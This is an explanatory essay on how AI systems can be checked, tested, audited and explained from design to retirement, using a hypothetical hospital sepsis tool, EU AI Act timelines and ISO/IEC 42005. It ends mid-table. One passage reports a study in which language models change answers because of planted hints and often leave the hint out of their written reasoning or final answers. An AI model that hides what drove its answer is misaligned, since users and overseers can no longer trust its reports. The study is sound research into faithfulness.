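# Verifiability of AI systems: how to check, test and assess them from design to retirement

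## What it means for an AI system to be verifiable

An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of a model, usually trained on examples, and the data, software, settings and people through which it acts. Developers and sellers make claims about these systems, such as that a tool is accurate or that a person approves everything it sends. A system is verifiable to the extent that someone with access to the right evidence can show whether such claims are true or false. A system can be verifiable even if nobody has checked it yet, while another may work well for years without any outsider being able to confirm that it does.

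Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems receive less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. These systems affect users, insurers and governments, who have little means to examine or contest them.

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction of the body to infection. The hospital has 2,000 admissions a month, 100 of them patients with sepsis. The tool's provider, the company that makes it available, claims that it catches at least 80% of sepsis cases while alerting on at most 15% of admissions. For the hospital, which is the tool's deployer, that means at least 80 cases caught and at most 300 admissions with an alert each month. If the tool performs exactly at both limits, 220 of the 300 alerts concern patients without sepsis, and 20 patients with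 sepsis get no alert. These results would satisfy the claim. A patient might have hoped it meant something more, but anyone checking the claim has to test what it states.

### A relation with four terms

Verifiability is better understood as a relation between a claim, a checker, the evidence available to that checker, and a standard of proof than as a property of the system alone. A change in any of the four can change whether a system is verifiable, even if the system itself stays the same.

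A claim about an AI system must be precise enough for evidence to count against it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives "our agent is safe" as an example of a claim too vague to check against any record. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email.) Zhao defines a claim about an agent as auditable when it specifies a policy and version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding. The records must also be obtainable. An auditor can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. A well-formed claim can become undecidable even if the agent hasn't changed, for example when a server's log for the crucial hour is lost as the firm moves its storage.

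The checker may be a colleague of the developers, a customer, a regulator or a court. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which deals with rules for large-scale AI development, uses "prover" for the party that wants to convince someone of its claim and "verifier" for the party that aims to check it. These parties may have different interests and seldom have the same files.

The standard of proof is how sure the checker needs to be. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks querying a system from outside, see a limited amount of internal information and mostly trust the company's statements. They can conclude that they found no evidence of some danger. At the highest, they would inspect hardware and tamper-evident records closely enough to detect deliberate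 deception, which Brundage and colleagues judged not yet feasible. The same claim could therefore pass at the first level and remain unproved at the fourth. The standard can also differ within the hospital. If the tool catches 83 of the 100 sepsis cases in one month, a ward manager may be satisfied. A court might reasonably ask for more months of data, because a tool whose true rate is somewhat below 80% could produce that figure by luck.

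### Who can check the sepsis tool

The provider has the model, the training data and its own test results, and it can rerun the tool on stored cases as often as it likes. But it may not be able to see what happens on the wards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this division of knowledge in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard. According to NIST, a model's developer knows the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users employ it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight.

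The hospital can use its charts to find out which of its 2,000 admissions had an alert and which patients had sepsis, provided that someone also looks for cases the tool missed. It can then check the 80% claim for its own patients without seeing inside the model. This is one reason to distinguish verifiability from explainability, which is how far anyone can give a person a true and understandable account of why a system produced an output.

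A patient has one chart at most. Suppose that a patient had sepsis and the tool gave no alert. The chart would prove a miss, but it would not refute the claim, which allows for 20 misses a month. To test the claim, the patient would also need the records of the other 99 people with sepsis, which the hospital has good reason to keep confidential. The hospital can therefore verify the claim and the provider can partly verify it, but the patient, who has the most at stake, cannot verify it at all. The patient could check the narrower claim that the tool gave no alert during this one admission, if the hospital records alerts in the chart.

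Publishing everything is not always a solution, because it would expose other patients' information and, at the companies Brundage and colleagues discuss, trade secrets and security measures. They propose an independent examiner who sees the confidential evidence and publishes a conclusion. This helps the patient only indirectly, because the patient must then trust the examiner instead of the provider, and needs some grounds for thinking that the examiner saw enough evidence and had no reason to be lenient.

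### Verification, validation and their neighbours

Several activities produce the evidence, and people often use their names loosely. Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that a system meeting those requirements does what its users need in the setting where they use it. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs, by a procedure others could repeat, and measuring the outputs. Monitoring means tracking its inputs, outputs and effects while people are using it. In an audit, someone examines a system or its maker against stated criteria and reports the result. An impact assessment is a documented inquiry into whom a system may benefit or harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it.

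NIST treats verification and validation as two kinds of evaluation with different goals, and testing as one of many methods for carrying out either. An engineer can verify a requirement by testing, by inspecting a design or, for some programs, by mathematical proof.

The distinction between verification and validation matters most in practice. NIST's outline takes both definitions from ISO 9000, an international quality standard, and adds that validation requires knowledge of the user, the use and the context. A provider can therefore do much of the verifying in its own offices, but it cannot validate the sepsis tool there. The tool could meet both of its numerical targets while most of its alerts arrive after doctors have begun treatment. It would then pass verification, because the requirement covered only cases caught and alerts given, but fail validation, because the hospital wanted earlier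 treatment and did not get it.

Writers use the term "verification" differently, however. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) connects verification with the design of a model and validation with whether the model satisfies the conditions for deployment. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming any specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Readers told that an AI system is "verified" need to know which requirements the checker used.

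### The stages of a system's life

Levene and colleagues, who work at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, follow an AI system from inception to retirement. They stress that the process is iterative, because a change at one point can require developers to return to an earlier one. Different questions can be answered at different points in the process.

| Stage | Question that a checker can answer | In the sepsis example |
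|---|---|---|
| Design | Whom might the system help or harm, and what must it achieve? | Is catching 80% of cases good enough for these patients? |
| Development | What data and components go into it, and where do they come from? | Whose records did the model learn from, and who decided which patients had sepsis? |
| Testing | Does this version meet its requirements on cases it has not met before? | On stored records, does it catch 80% of cases and alert on no more than 15% of admissions? |
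| Release | Is the installed version the one that passed the tests, and does it suit the place? | Do alerts reach a nurse in time to matter? |
| Operation | Does the claim still hold, and what happened in a disputed case? | How many of last month's 100 cases did the tool catch? |
| Updates | Which earlier results still apply to the changed system? | Does a new alert threshold mean more missed cases? |
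| Retirement | Can anyone still examine past decisions once the system is off? | Who keeps the alert records, and for how long? |

Some of these questions can be answered only for a limited time. Developers can easily write down where the training records came from during development, but this may be impossible to reconstruct three years later. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a model, the software around it or its users' behaviour can make a sound audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the assumptions on which each conclusion depends.

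### Why learned systems are harder to check

Levene and colleagues compare a learned system with a program that sorts numbers into ascending order. Any list of numbers has only one correct result, so a wrong output reveals a fault in the code. Nobody can write such a complete specification for recognising sepsis. If clinicians could state exactly which combinations of readings indicate sepsis, a programmer could code that rule and the system would not need to learn. Developers have past cases instead, and can only require that a certain proportion of outputs be correct, so one wrong output does not show that the system is faulty. According to NIST's outline, developers cannot turn some objectives into testable criteria at all.

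The second difficulty is that the behaviour depends on data. An inspector who reads all of the sepsis tool's code will learn how the training worked but very little about which patients the model misses. The inspector may have no access to the data or may find it too extensive to review, and NIST adds that training examples can interact in ways that are hard to reason about. The usual way to check complicated software is to test each unit and then how the units fit together, but this works poorly on a model whose abilities are not divided into separate units. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is "not generally achievable" for large models, according to NIST.

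Outputs may also vary from one run to the next. Many systems that generate text choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Others keep learning after release and come to respond differently to the same input, and Levene and colleagues call machine learning non-deterministic in this sense. But a sepsis model that its developers have frozen will normally give the same score for the same readings. Where outputs do vary, a single run is weak evidence, so the checker has to make many runs and report a likelihood. The sample of test cases then needs as much care as the system, because a likelihood measured on unrepresentative cases does not generalise.

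Finally, outside suppliers can change parts of a system. Suppose that the sepsis tool uses another company's language model, over the internet, to read doctors' notes. If that company replaces its model, last year's test results no longer describe the system in use, even though neither the provider nor the hospital has changed anything. NIST observes that long supply chains limit how well each participant can understand what the others have made. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's advanced model is fully credible only if an auditor has examined that model too.

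Ordinary software has milder forms of all these problems. Large programs also rarely have complete specifications, and they too rely on other people's code. Systems can still be tested without a proof, just as medicine has long tested drugs whose workings nobody fully understood. Evidence about learned systems relies more on measurement and less on proof than evidence about ordinary software does.

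### Where the demand comes from

Calls for verifiability appear in statements of principle, research programmes and the work of standards bodies, with a somewhat different purpose in each. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) compares 36 prominent documents on AI principles and sorts their contents into eight themes. It lists "verifiability and replicability" under accountability, along with impact assessment and auditing. This placement makes sense because it is difficult to hold anyone responsible for a system if no one can establish what it did. The survey covers stated principles, so it does not show whether organisations let anyone check their systems.

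In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) describe part of a £33 million British research programme on systems that decide and act without human control, such as a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress. They argue that trustworthiness in traditional machines often amounts to reliability, but that once a machine makes its own decisions, people also want to know whether it decides for their benefit, a quality the paper calls "beneficiality". Reliability is desirable only if the machine is beneficial, because a robot with harmful aims would be less dangerous if it often broke down. The paper also cites real systems that covertly pollute more than the law allows, which may nonetheless be very reliable.

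Benefit is much harder to check than reliability, because it concerns why a system does something as well as what it does, and a checker must first decide whose benefit counts. A sepsis tool could reliably save the hospital money while doing little for patients. Mousavi and colleagues do not expect any one technique to be enough, and they propose combining mathematical proof, simulation, testing and checks on the running system. They also envisage a store of components for autonomous systems, each verified when it is submitted and again as it evolves.

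In the United States, this work is usually called "test, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft four-stage method for designing an assessment to suit an organisation's own system. NIST says the purpose of TEVV is to provide evidence that a system can meet individual or organisational goals while keeping negative impacts low. In August 2026 it was still inviting comments on how to define the four words. The emphasis differs from that of Fjeld and colleagues, because a company could carry out TEVV very thoroughly but keep every result to itself, leaving the patient with one chart no better off.

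### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, turns part of this demand into law. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists, among others, software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Other systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products, and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment.

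The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product law. The sepsis tool is a medical device, so the August 2028 date would probably apply to it, provided its class of device needs third-party assessment.

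Even then, the duties will not apply to every tool in use. A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool in 2029 might therefore get one that the high-risk rules do not yet cover, and it would do well to ask when the first copy went on sale.

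The Act also relies on technical standards that are mostly unfinished. A high-risk system that conforms to the official European standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers manage quality, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service that was updated that month. The rest were still in development, so checkers still have few agreed measures for judging whether a particular system complies with the law.

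## How being checkable differs from being explainable

An explanation gives the reason a system produced an output, while verification establishes whether a claim about the system is true. The hospital in the sepsis example might want to know both why the tool gave an alert for one patient last night and whether it catches at least 80% of cases. A nurse who learns that a fast pulse and falling blood pressure set off the alert still doesn't know how many patients the tool misses. A statistician could find that it caught 83 of last month's 100 cases without knowing what set off any of the alerts.

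### The four combinations

Some systems are both checkable and explainable. AnFiSA is a program that sorts genetic variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference. It applies an ordered list of rules to each variant, and selects or rejects the variant according to the first rule whose condition holds. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a list that selected 55 variants from a dataset of about 5.6 million. For one variant in a gene called OBSCN, the paper's shortened record shows 13 rules whose conditions did not hold and a fourteenth that selected the variant because of how the person had inherited changes in that gene. This explanation is complete, and anyone with the rules and the data can repeat the steps. The software also checks the rules before they run, and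 rejects a rule that is labelled as using evidence about a single variant but draws on evidence about a whole gene. The record cannot establish whether the 55 variants cause disease.

The sepsis tool is not explainable if its model is a large neural network whose calculations nobody can put into words, but it is still checkable because the hospital can compare the alerts with its charts.

A system can also be explainable without being checkable. A bank might give applicants points for income and for years in a job, and lend to anyone with 60 points or more. A clerk could fully explain any refusal. But if the bank also claims that most of the people it refuses would have failed to repay, nobody can check this, because the bank never lends to them. The bank could make the claim checkable by lending to a random sample of applicants with fewer than 60 points, which would cost money and would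 not change the explanations. If it instead replaced the points with a large neural network and changed nothing else, nobody could explain its decisions and the claim would still be uncheckable.

### The case for putting verification first

The argument for relying on verification is strongest in medicine, where a good record of results may matter more to a patient than an explanation of them. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) concluded that, for decisions about individual patients, existing explainability methods were unlikely to win the trust of health workers, make the decisions transparent or reduce bias. Until suitable methods exist, they recommended rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct route to these goals. They also cautioned against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

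Explanations may even do harm. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes research by Ghassemi suggesting that people find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate. *To explain or not to explain*, an article on clinical decision support, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. A doctor who gets an unexplained alert might examine the patient, but if the alert comes with a plausible reason, the doctor may feel that somebody has already done the thinking.

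Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, extend the argument from medicine to regulation in general. They use "validation" for ensuring that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, which is closer to ordinary performance testing than to the question of whether a system meets its users' needs. In their view it is more practical than explanation because it concerns outcomes, and a regulator can assess outcomes without following the process behind them. They sort systems along two axes, validity and explainability:

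| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Reliable and understandable, such as a simple regression model for managing stock | Reliable but inscrutable, such as many deep learning systems |
| Not valid | Understandable but provisional, suited to trials under supervision | Unreliable and inscrutable, such as a flawed credit-scoring system |

Each category needs different treatment. Regulators could let developers test the provisional systems in a "sandbox", a controlled setting with lighter rules. Systems that are both unreliable and inscrutable need audits and stress tests before release, and some should be banned. For reliable but opaque systems, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel want accountability rules, liability and incentives for openness. They add that validation must not become an excuse for opacity where an explanation would be affordable and useful.

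The typology's validity axis records the result of a check, but not whether anyone can carry one out. An explainable system that hasn't been tested enough counts as "pre-valid". Opaque systems have no equivalent category, so a promising but untested neural network has no obvious place in the table. Validity also depends on the setting, so a sepsis tool could move from the top row to the bottom when a second hospital installs it. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel leave to future research how far anyone can assess validity in systems that change.

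The argument for validation is most convincing where someone eventually learns the right answer. It is much less useful to a doctor who has one prediction for one patient and cannot yet tell whether it is correct.

### Checking a system on what the user already knows

Patil and Heinrichs (2022), in *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, propose a way to help that doctor. They use "verifiability" more narrowly than usual, to mean a feature that designers build into a system. The system makes the prediction that the user wants but cannot check, along with others that the user can check immediately.

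Their example is a system that predicts Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The developers train a neural network on scans from people whose diagnosis, age and sex they know. The network turns each scan into an internal summary, which engineers call a latent representation, and predicts the diagnosis, age and sex from that summary. It isn't given the person's age or sex, so it has to infer both from the scan. For a new patient, the doctor compares the predicted age and sex with the actual ones. If they agree, the doctor has some reason to rely on the diagnosis too. If the system takes a woman of 45 for a man of 70, the doctor has reason to doubt everything it computed from that scan.

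How much reason depends on how often the errors occur together. Suppose that the diagnosis is wrong in 5% of cases, and that the check fails in 50% of those cases but in only 4% of the others. For 1,000 patients, this gives:

| | Diagnosis wrong | Diagnosis right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check fails | 25 | 38 | 63 |
| Check passes | 25 | 912 | 937 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 63 patients with a failed check, 25 have a wrong diagnosis, so a failed check raises the chance of error from 5% to about 40%. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

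P(wrong | check fails) = (0.50 × 0.05) / (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95) = 0.025 / 0.063 ≈ 0.40

A passed check lowers the chance of error only modestly, from 5% to 2.7%, and half of the wrong diagnoses still pass.

Patil and Heinrichs admit that the system could be wrong in all its predictions at once. They think this very unlikely if the predictions are "somewhat independent of each other". But the method would be useless if the check were independent of the diagnosis, because the user needs a check that tends to fail when the diagnosis is wrong. If the check failed for 6.3% of patients whether or not the diagnosis was right, there would again be 63 failures, and only about three of them (5%) would involve a wrong diagnosis, the same rate as before anyone looked at the check.

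Independence is useful between one check and another. Suppose a second check has the same error rates as the first and that, among wrong diagnoses and also among right ones, failing one check doesn't make failing the other more likely. The chance that a diagnosis is wrong then rises to about 89% if it fails both checks, which happens for only about 14 patients in 1,000.

Some causes of error would plausibly affect the age estimate and the diagnosis together. If a clerk attaches the wrong person's scan to the record, or the scanner distorts the image, both may be wrong. But an early case of the disease that leaves few traces in the brain could produce a wrong diagnosis and a good estimate of age. Finding out how often each happens requires cases in which the true diagnosis eventually became known, so the method still needs ground truth. Patil and Heinrichs accept this in part. They suggest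 that another model could turn the checks into a measure of confidence, provided that developers train it on past cases with reliable answers.

Patil and Heinrichs raise other objections themselves. They have no general method for choosing checks, which need to differ between diseases, and a badly chosen check would make the whole arrangement "just a gimmick". Extra predictions can also make the main one less accurate if they require the network to summarise the scan differently. One could also object that the method conceals the system's opacity instead of removing it. They reply that opacity may prove unsolvable as systems become more complex, and that their method is a way to live with it.

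The proposal also has a problem with how it treats bias. Patil and Heinrichs suggest using suspected sources of bias, such as sex, as checks, but they also suggest that the system should predict unwanted influences in the data no better than chance. Sex could be treated either way. If the network can predict a patient's sex from its internal summary, that information is also available to the diagnosis, so designers would have to decide in advance whether they want it there.

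In *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to AI controllers that divide a mobile network's radio capacity among three types of service. They trained a separate, simpler model to infer from a user's traffic which service that user has, something the network operator already knows. The model was right for 82% of samples with one controller and 91% with another. A mismatch between the inferred and actual service can warn the operator that traffic has changed or that the controller learned something wrong. It can also be the simpler model's mistake, so an operator would want to know how much more often the controller errs when there is a mismatch.

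### What explanations can find

Good test results do not guarantee that a system works for the right reasons. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to be able to count around 1900. Hans gave the correct answer about 90% of the time by picking up on the questioner's reactions. The paper also describes a program that won a well-known competition for recognising objects in photographs. It recognised boats by the water around them, trains by the rails, and horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures. The organisers and participants overlooked the watermark for years. Because the test photographs carried it too, the program's high score was accurate but was weak evidence that it could recognise horses.

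Researchers exposed the fault with heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to an output. When they grouped the heat maps for horse pictures, they found four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other surroundings, and two on the watermark, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Samek and Müller point out that an explanation can sometimes reveal such a fault from a single image, whereas conventional testing needs a large set.

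A tester could also have checked whether the system relied on the watermark by using horse pictures without watermarks, or by pasting a watermark onto a picture of a car. But the tester would first have needed a reason to suspect the watermark, which the explanation provided. The explanation also helps with the repair, since developers who know about the watermark can remove it from the training pictures and test again. A low score on new pictures would have told them only that something was wrong. Similarly, the sepsis tool might depend heavily on whether a doctor has already ordered a test for infection. It could then catch 80% of cases and still be of little use, because it would mostly find patients whom a doctor already suspected of having sepsis.

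Testing the system in new places helps but may not be enough. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a review of studies, warns that a model could keep acceptable accuracy in a new clinic while relying on different features there. A clinic that checked only accuracy would miss this change in features.

### Explanations as something owed

People affected by a decision have a different interest from developers. Someone refused a loan may want to contest the refusal, and evidence that the bank's system is right 95% of the time does not help them do so. An explanation that gives their income as €1,800 might help if they earn €2,800. Samek and Müller add that giving reasons is part of how people treat one another, as when a doctor explains a therapy before asking for consent. They think this holds even when the patient lacks the medical knowledge to check the explanation.

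Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly recognises this interest by giving people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system that the Act lists by use, apart from one excepted category. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording does not require an account of the model's internal calculations. The right would probably not help the sepsis patient, because the tool counts as high-risk through product law and not through the list.

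It is less clear when the right begins. The EU AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the amendment that postponed the rules for the listed high-risk systems to December 2027 left the Act's general starting date unchanged. A person refused a loan between those dates may therefore face a dispute over whether the right already applies.

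In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give applicants the specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Proof that a lender's system is accurate on average would not satisfy this requirement.

How far verification could replace explanation therefore depends on what the explanation is for. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish five purposes: winning acceptance for a system, justifying single decisions, revealing faulty reasoning, improving models, and helping people learn about the world or the business. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the sepsis tool could reasonably do without an explanation if the test results were strong enough. Checks like those Patil and Heinrichs propose can catch some faulty outputs. Developers can also improve a model without explanations,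 by trial and error, though less efficiently. But verifying a general claim cannot justify a decision to the person it concerns or explain why a pattern holds.

### Explanations need checking too

Some writers treat explanation, like reproducibility, as a way to verify a system. This works only if the explanation is true, and a false explanation can look exactly like a true one. Martens and colleagues describe a lender's explanation that cites stable employment, although the model does not use it. In another of their examples, the lender accurately tells a woman that a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan would have secured approval, but withholds that being a man would also have been enough.

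Heat maps are "post-hoc" explanations, meaning that a second procedure produces them after the model has given its output. One common type, the saliency map, measures how much the output would change if each part of the image changed slightly. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* argues that such a map describes the model's behaviour only near one image, so it cannot establish that the model works properly in general.

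In an October 2022 study, researchers at Harvard, Stanford and New York University tested seven widely used saliency methods, which produce heat maps, on chest X-rays. They measured how accurately each method located signs of ten common conditions, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, and compared the results with human experts' judgement, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that the heat maps consistently did worse than radiologists. This is good evidence against using them to show a doctor where the disease is, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the model, because a faithful map would also disagree with the radiologist if the model relied on the wrong part of the X-ray.

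A more direct test is to alter the model and see whether its saliency map changes. Many saliency maps do not depend on what the model has learned, according to *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, a study of skin-cancer images. Such maps often do little more than trace edges. This is especially misleading for skin cancer because doctors use a mole's border in diagnosis, so a map that only traces outlines can appear to show medical insight.

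Another kind of explanation is a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether this reasoning mentions what changed the answer. Twelve models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option, for a total of 41,832 runs. If a model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning openly relied on the hint.

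One of the hints only reordered the options and changed few answers, so Young left it out of the main analysis. The other five changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases (69.7%). This rate depended heavily on the hint, and also on how the reasoning was judged. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and had three other language models vote on the unclear cases, gave a different rate.

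| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
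| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large difference for the professor hint is probably because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. By Claude Sonnet 4's judgement, individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the rate was almost unrelated to model size. The ranking also depended on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve models under the second procedure and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

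Users often see a model's final answer but not its reasoning. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in about 28.6%, by a rougher keyword count. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes the gap as a sign that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. That seems too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, users who read only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

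These percentages depend on the experimental set-up. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas an earlier study with less explicit hints had found 39%. The method also detects only influences that the experimenter planted. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. On other questions, a model may keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

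### Explanations that consist of checkable statements

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes that an explanation of part of a model must contain a hypothesis about what that part does and evidence that the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is verifiable if the intended audience accepts some method as adequate for testing it. The method may be a mathematical derivation, or an experiment such as removing the part and observing what changes.

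For instance, part of a model that predicts disease might compute a(age − 50)² + b, where a is positive. The hypothesis is that this part makes risk lowest at 50 and higher on either side. The evidence is that the curve's slope, 2a(age − 50), is zero at age 50 and increases with age. A patient can understand the hypothesis and leave the evidence to a statistician. By this standard, a heat map or a list of important features can be evidence for an explanation but is not yet an explanation itself.

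Explaining a whole model requires explaining every part and how the parts combine. This is why Merry and colleagues doubt that a formula with 10,000 terms is explainable in any useful sense, even though each term is simple. Saying that the terms are added together is true but helps almost nobody understand the formula. Dense neural networks present a different problem, because they have no obvious parts. Even a tiny one with 336 connections contains about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections, and researchers have no guide to which of these sets do something a person could describe.

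Merry and colleagues did succeed in explaining PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of heart and circulatory disease. They wrote 12 explanations for its 12 predictors, four for groups of predictors and one for the whole model. AI tools drafted the explanations, and the researchers checked them against the original publications. They acknowledge that this work takes a lot of time, and that their criterion does not determine whether an explanation is useful to the person who receives it. Relying on what an audience accepts is another weakness, because the people who most need protection from a bad explanation may be the quickest to accept it.

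Even a fully verified explanation describes only the model. Merry and colleagues write, "A model can be inherently explainable but wrong." We can confirm from PREDICT's mathematics that the model raises a patient's estimated risk by about 7–8% for each additional year of age, but checking whether patients' real risk rises by that much requires records of who later fell ill.

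## Assessing who may be affected before a system is used

Before anyone tests a tool for detecting sepsis, someone has to decide what to count, such as missed cases, ignored alerts or needless antibiotics. Organisations make such decisions in an impact assessment, ideally while the design is still easy to change. An impact assessment is a forecast, so nobody can verify most of it when the hospital signs it. People can check it later if the hospital specifies what to measure for each forecast and when.

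In May 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment*, usually called ISO/IEC 42005. It gives guidance to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems on assessing how those systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. For example, a hospital would use the assessment to record that a patient could die if sepsis is missed, even if its ordinary risk register lists the missed case as a possible lawsuit.

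The guidance is voluntary, and it does not require certification, according to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS. A hospital can therefore say that it follows the standard even if no outsider has confirmed this. Anyone who wants to check the claim needs the documents that each step produces.

### The steps and what they produce

The organisation first writes down at which stages it will assess a system, how often it will update the assessment and which events will reopen it. ISO/IEC's final draft of January 2025 lists changes that should make an organisation consider a new assessment. These include changes in the intended use, the users or customers' expectations; in the system's data, type, performance or operating environment; and in the law, contracts, internal policies, affected parties, locations or sectors. The hospital would review its assessment if it extended the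 sepsis tool from adults to children, or if the provider retrained the model.

ISO/IEC calls for the new assessment to be done before the organisation makes the change. This works for planned changes, but performance can also fall, or the kinds of patients who arrive can shift, without anyone planning it. The hospital's list of triggers should therefore include some measurements. For example, the hospital might reopen the assessment if the tool catches fewer than 70 of the 100 sepsis cases in any month. A result that low would occur less than 1% of the time if the tool's true detection rate were 80%.

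An organisation with dozens of AI systems may not want to assess all of them fully. It can use a shorter assessment to pick out the high-risk ones, provided it records what it means by "high-risk".

The organisation next defines the scope by writing down what the assessment covers, which can be the whole system or one component. It should also state its own role, such as supplying data or selling the finished product. Where several AI systems are connected, ISO/IEC suggests considering a single assessment. For example, a sepsis tool, a fall detector and a heart monitor might all send alerts to the same nurse. If each is assessed separately, its number of alerts might seem acceptable even though the total is more than one person can handle.

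The organisation then names the people who will set the scope, find the resources, talk to affected groups, report the results and arrange approval. These people need the right experience and access to information. For example, a hospital doctor responsible for assessing missed cases can do little more than repeat the provider's marketing claims if they have no right to see its test results.

Before assessing harms, the organisation sets thresholds for "sensitive" and "restricted" uses and decides what happens when a system meets them. A sensitive use can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies, and a restricted use is one that laws, contracts or the organisation's own policies limit. CMS says the thresholds should draw on legal requirements, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art. The hospital might send every tool that influences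 urgent treatment to its ethics committee. It should decide this early, because a team that already likes a product may be tempted to set the threshold so that the product avoids review.

The assessment describes the system, its data, its model, where it will be used, the people affected, and the likely benefits and harms. It also covers failures and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the provider did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. For example, a busy nurse might misuse the sepsis tool by taking the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well.

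In the analysis, the organisation estimates how large and how likely each effect is, and considers how its objectives interact. For example, if the hospital lowers the alert threshold, the tool will miss fewer cases but give more false alerts. The organisation then ranks the harms and decides what to do about each. Finally, it writes a report for its managers and, where appropriate, a version for outsiders that omits sensitive details.

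The approval step produces a signature and any conditions attached to it. CMS adds that the procedure should specify who signs and when the organisation needs external validation. The signatory must be free to refuse, which is doubtful if the hospital has already paid for the tool. The last step, monitoring and review, produces dated updates that compare the forecasts with what happened.

### Who the sepsis tool could harm

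The table below is a short version of what the hospital's assessment might contain. The numbers are based on the tool performing exactly at its claimed limits, with 20 missed cases and 220 false alerts a month.

| Affected group | Harm | Severity | Likelihood | Measure | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
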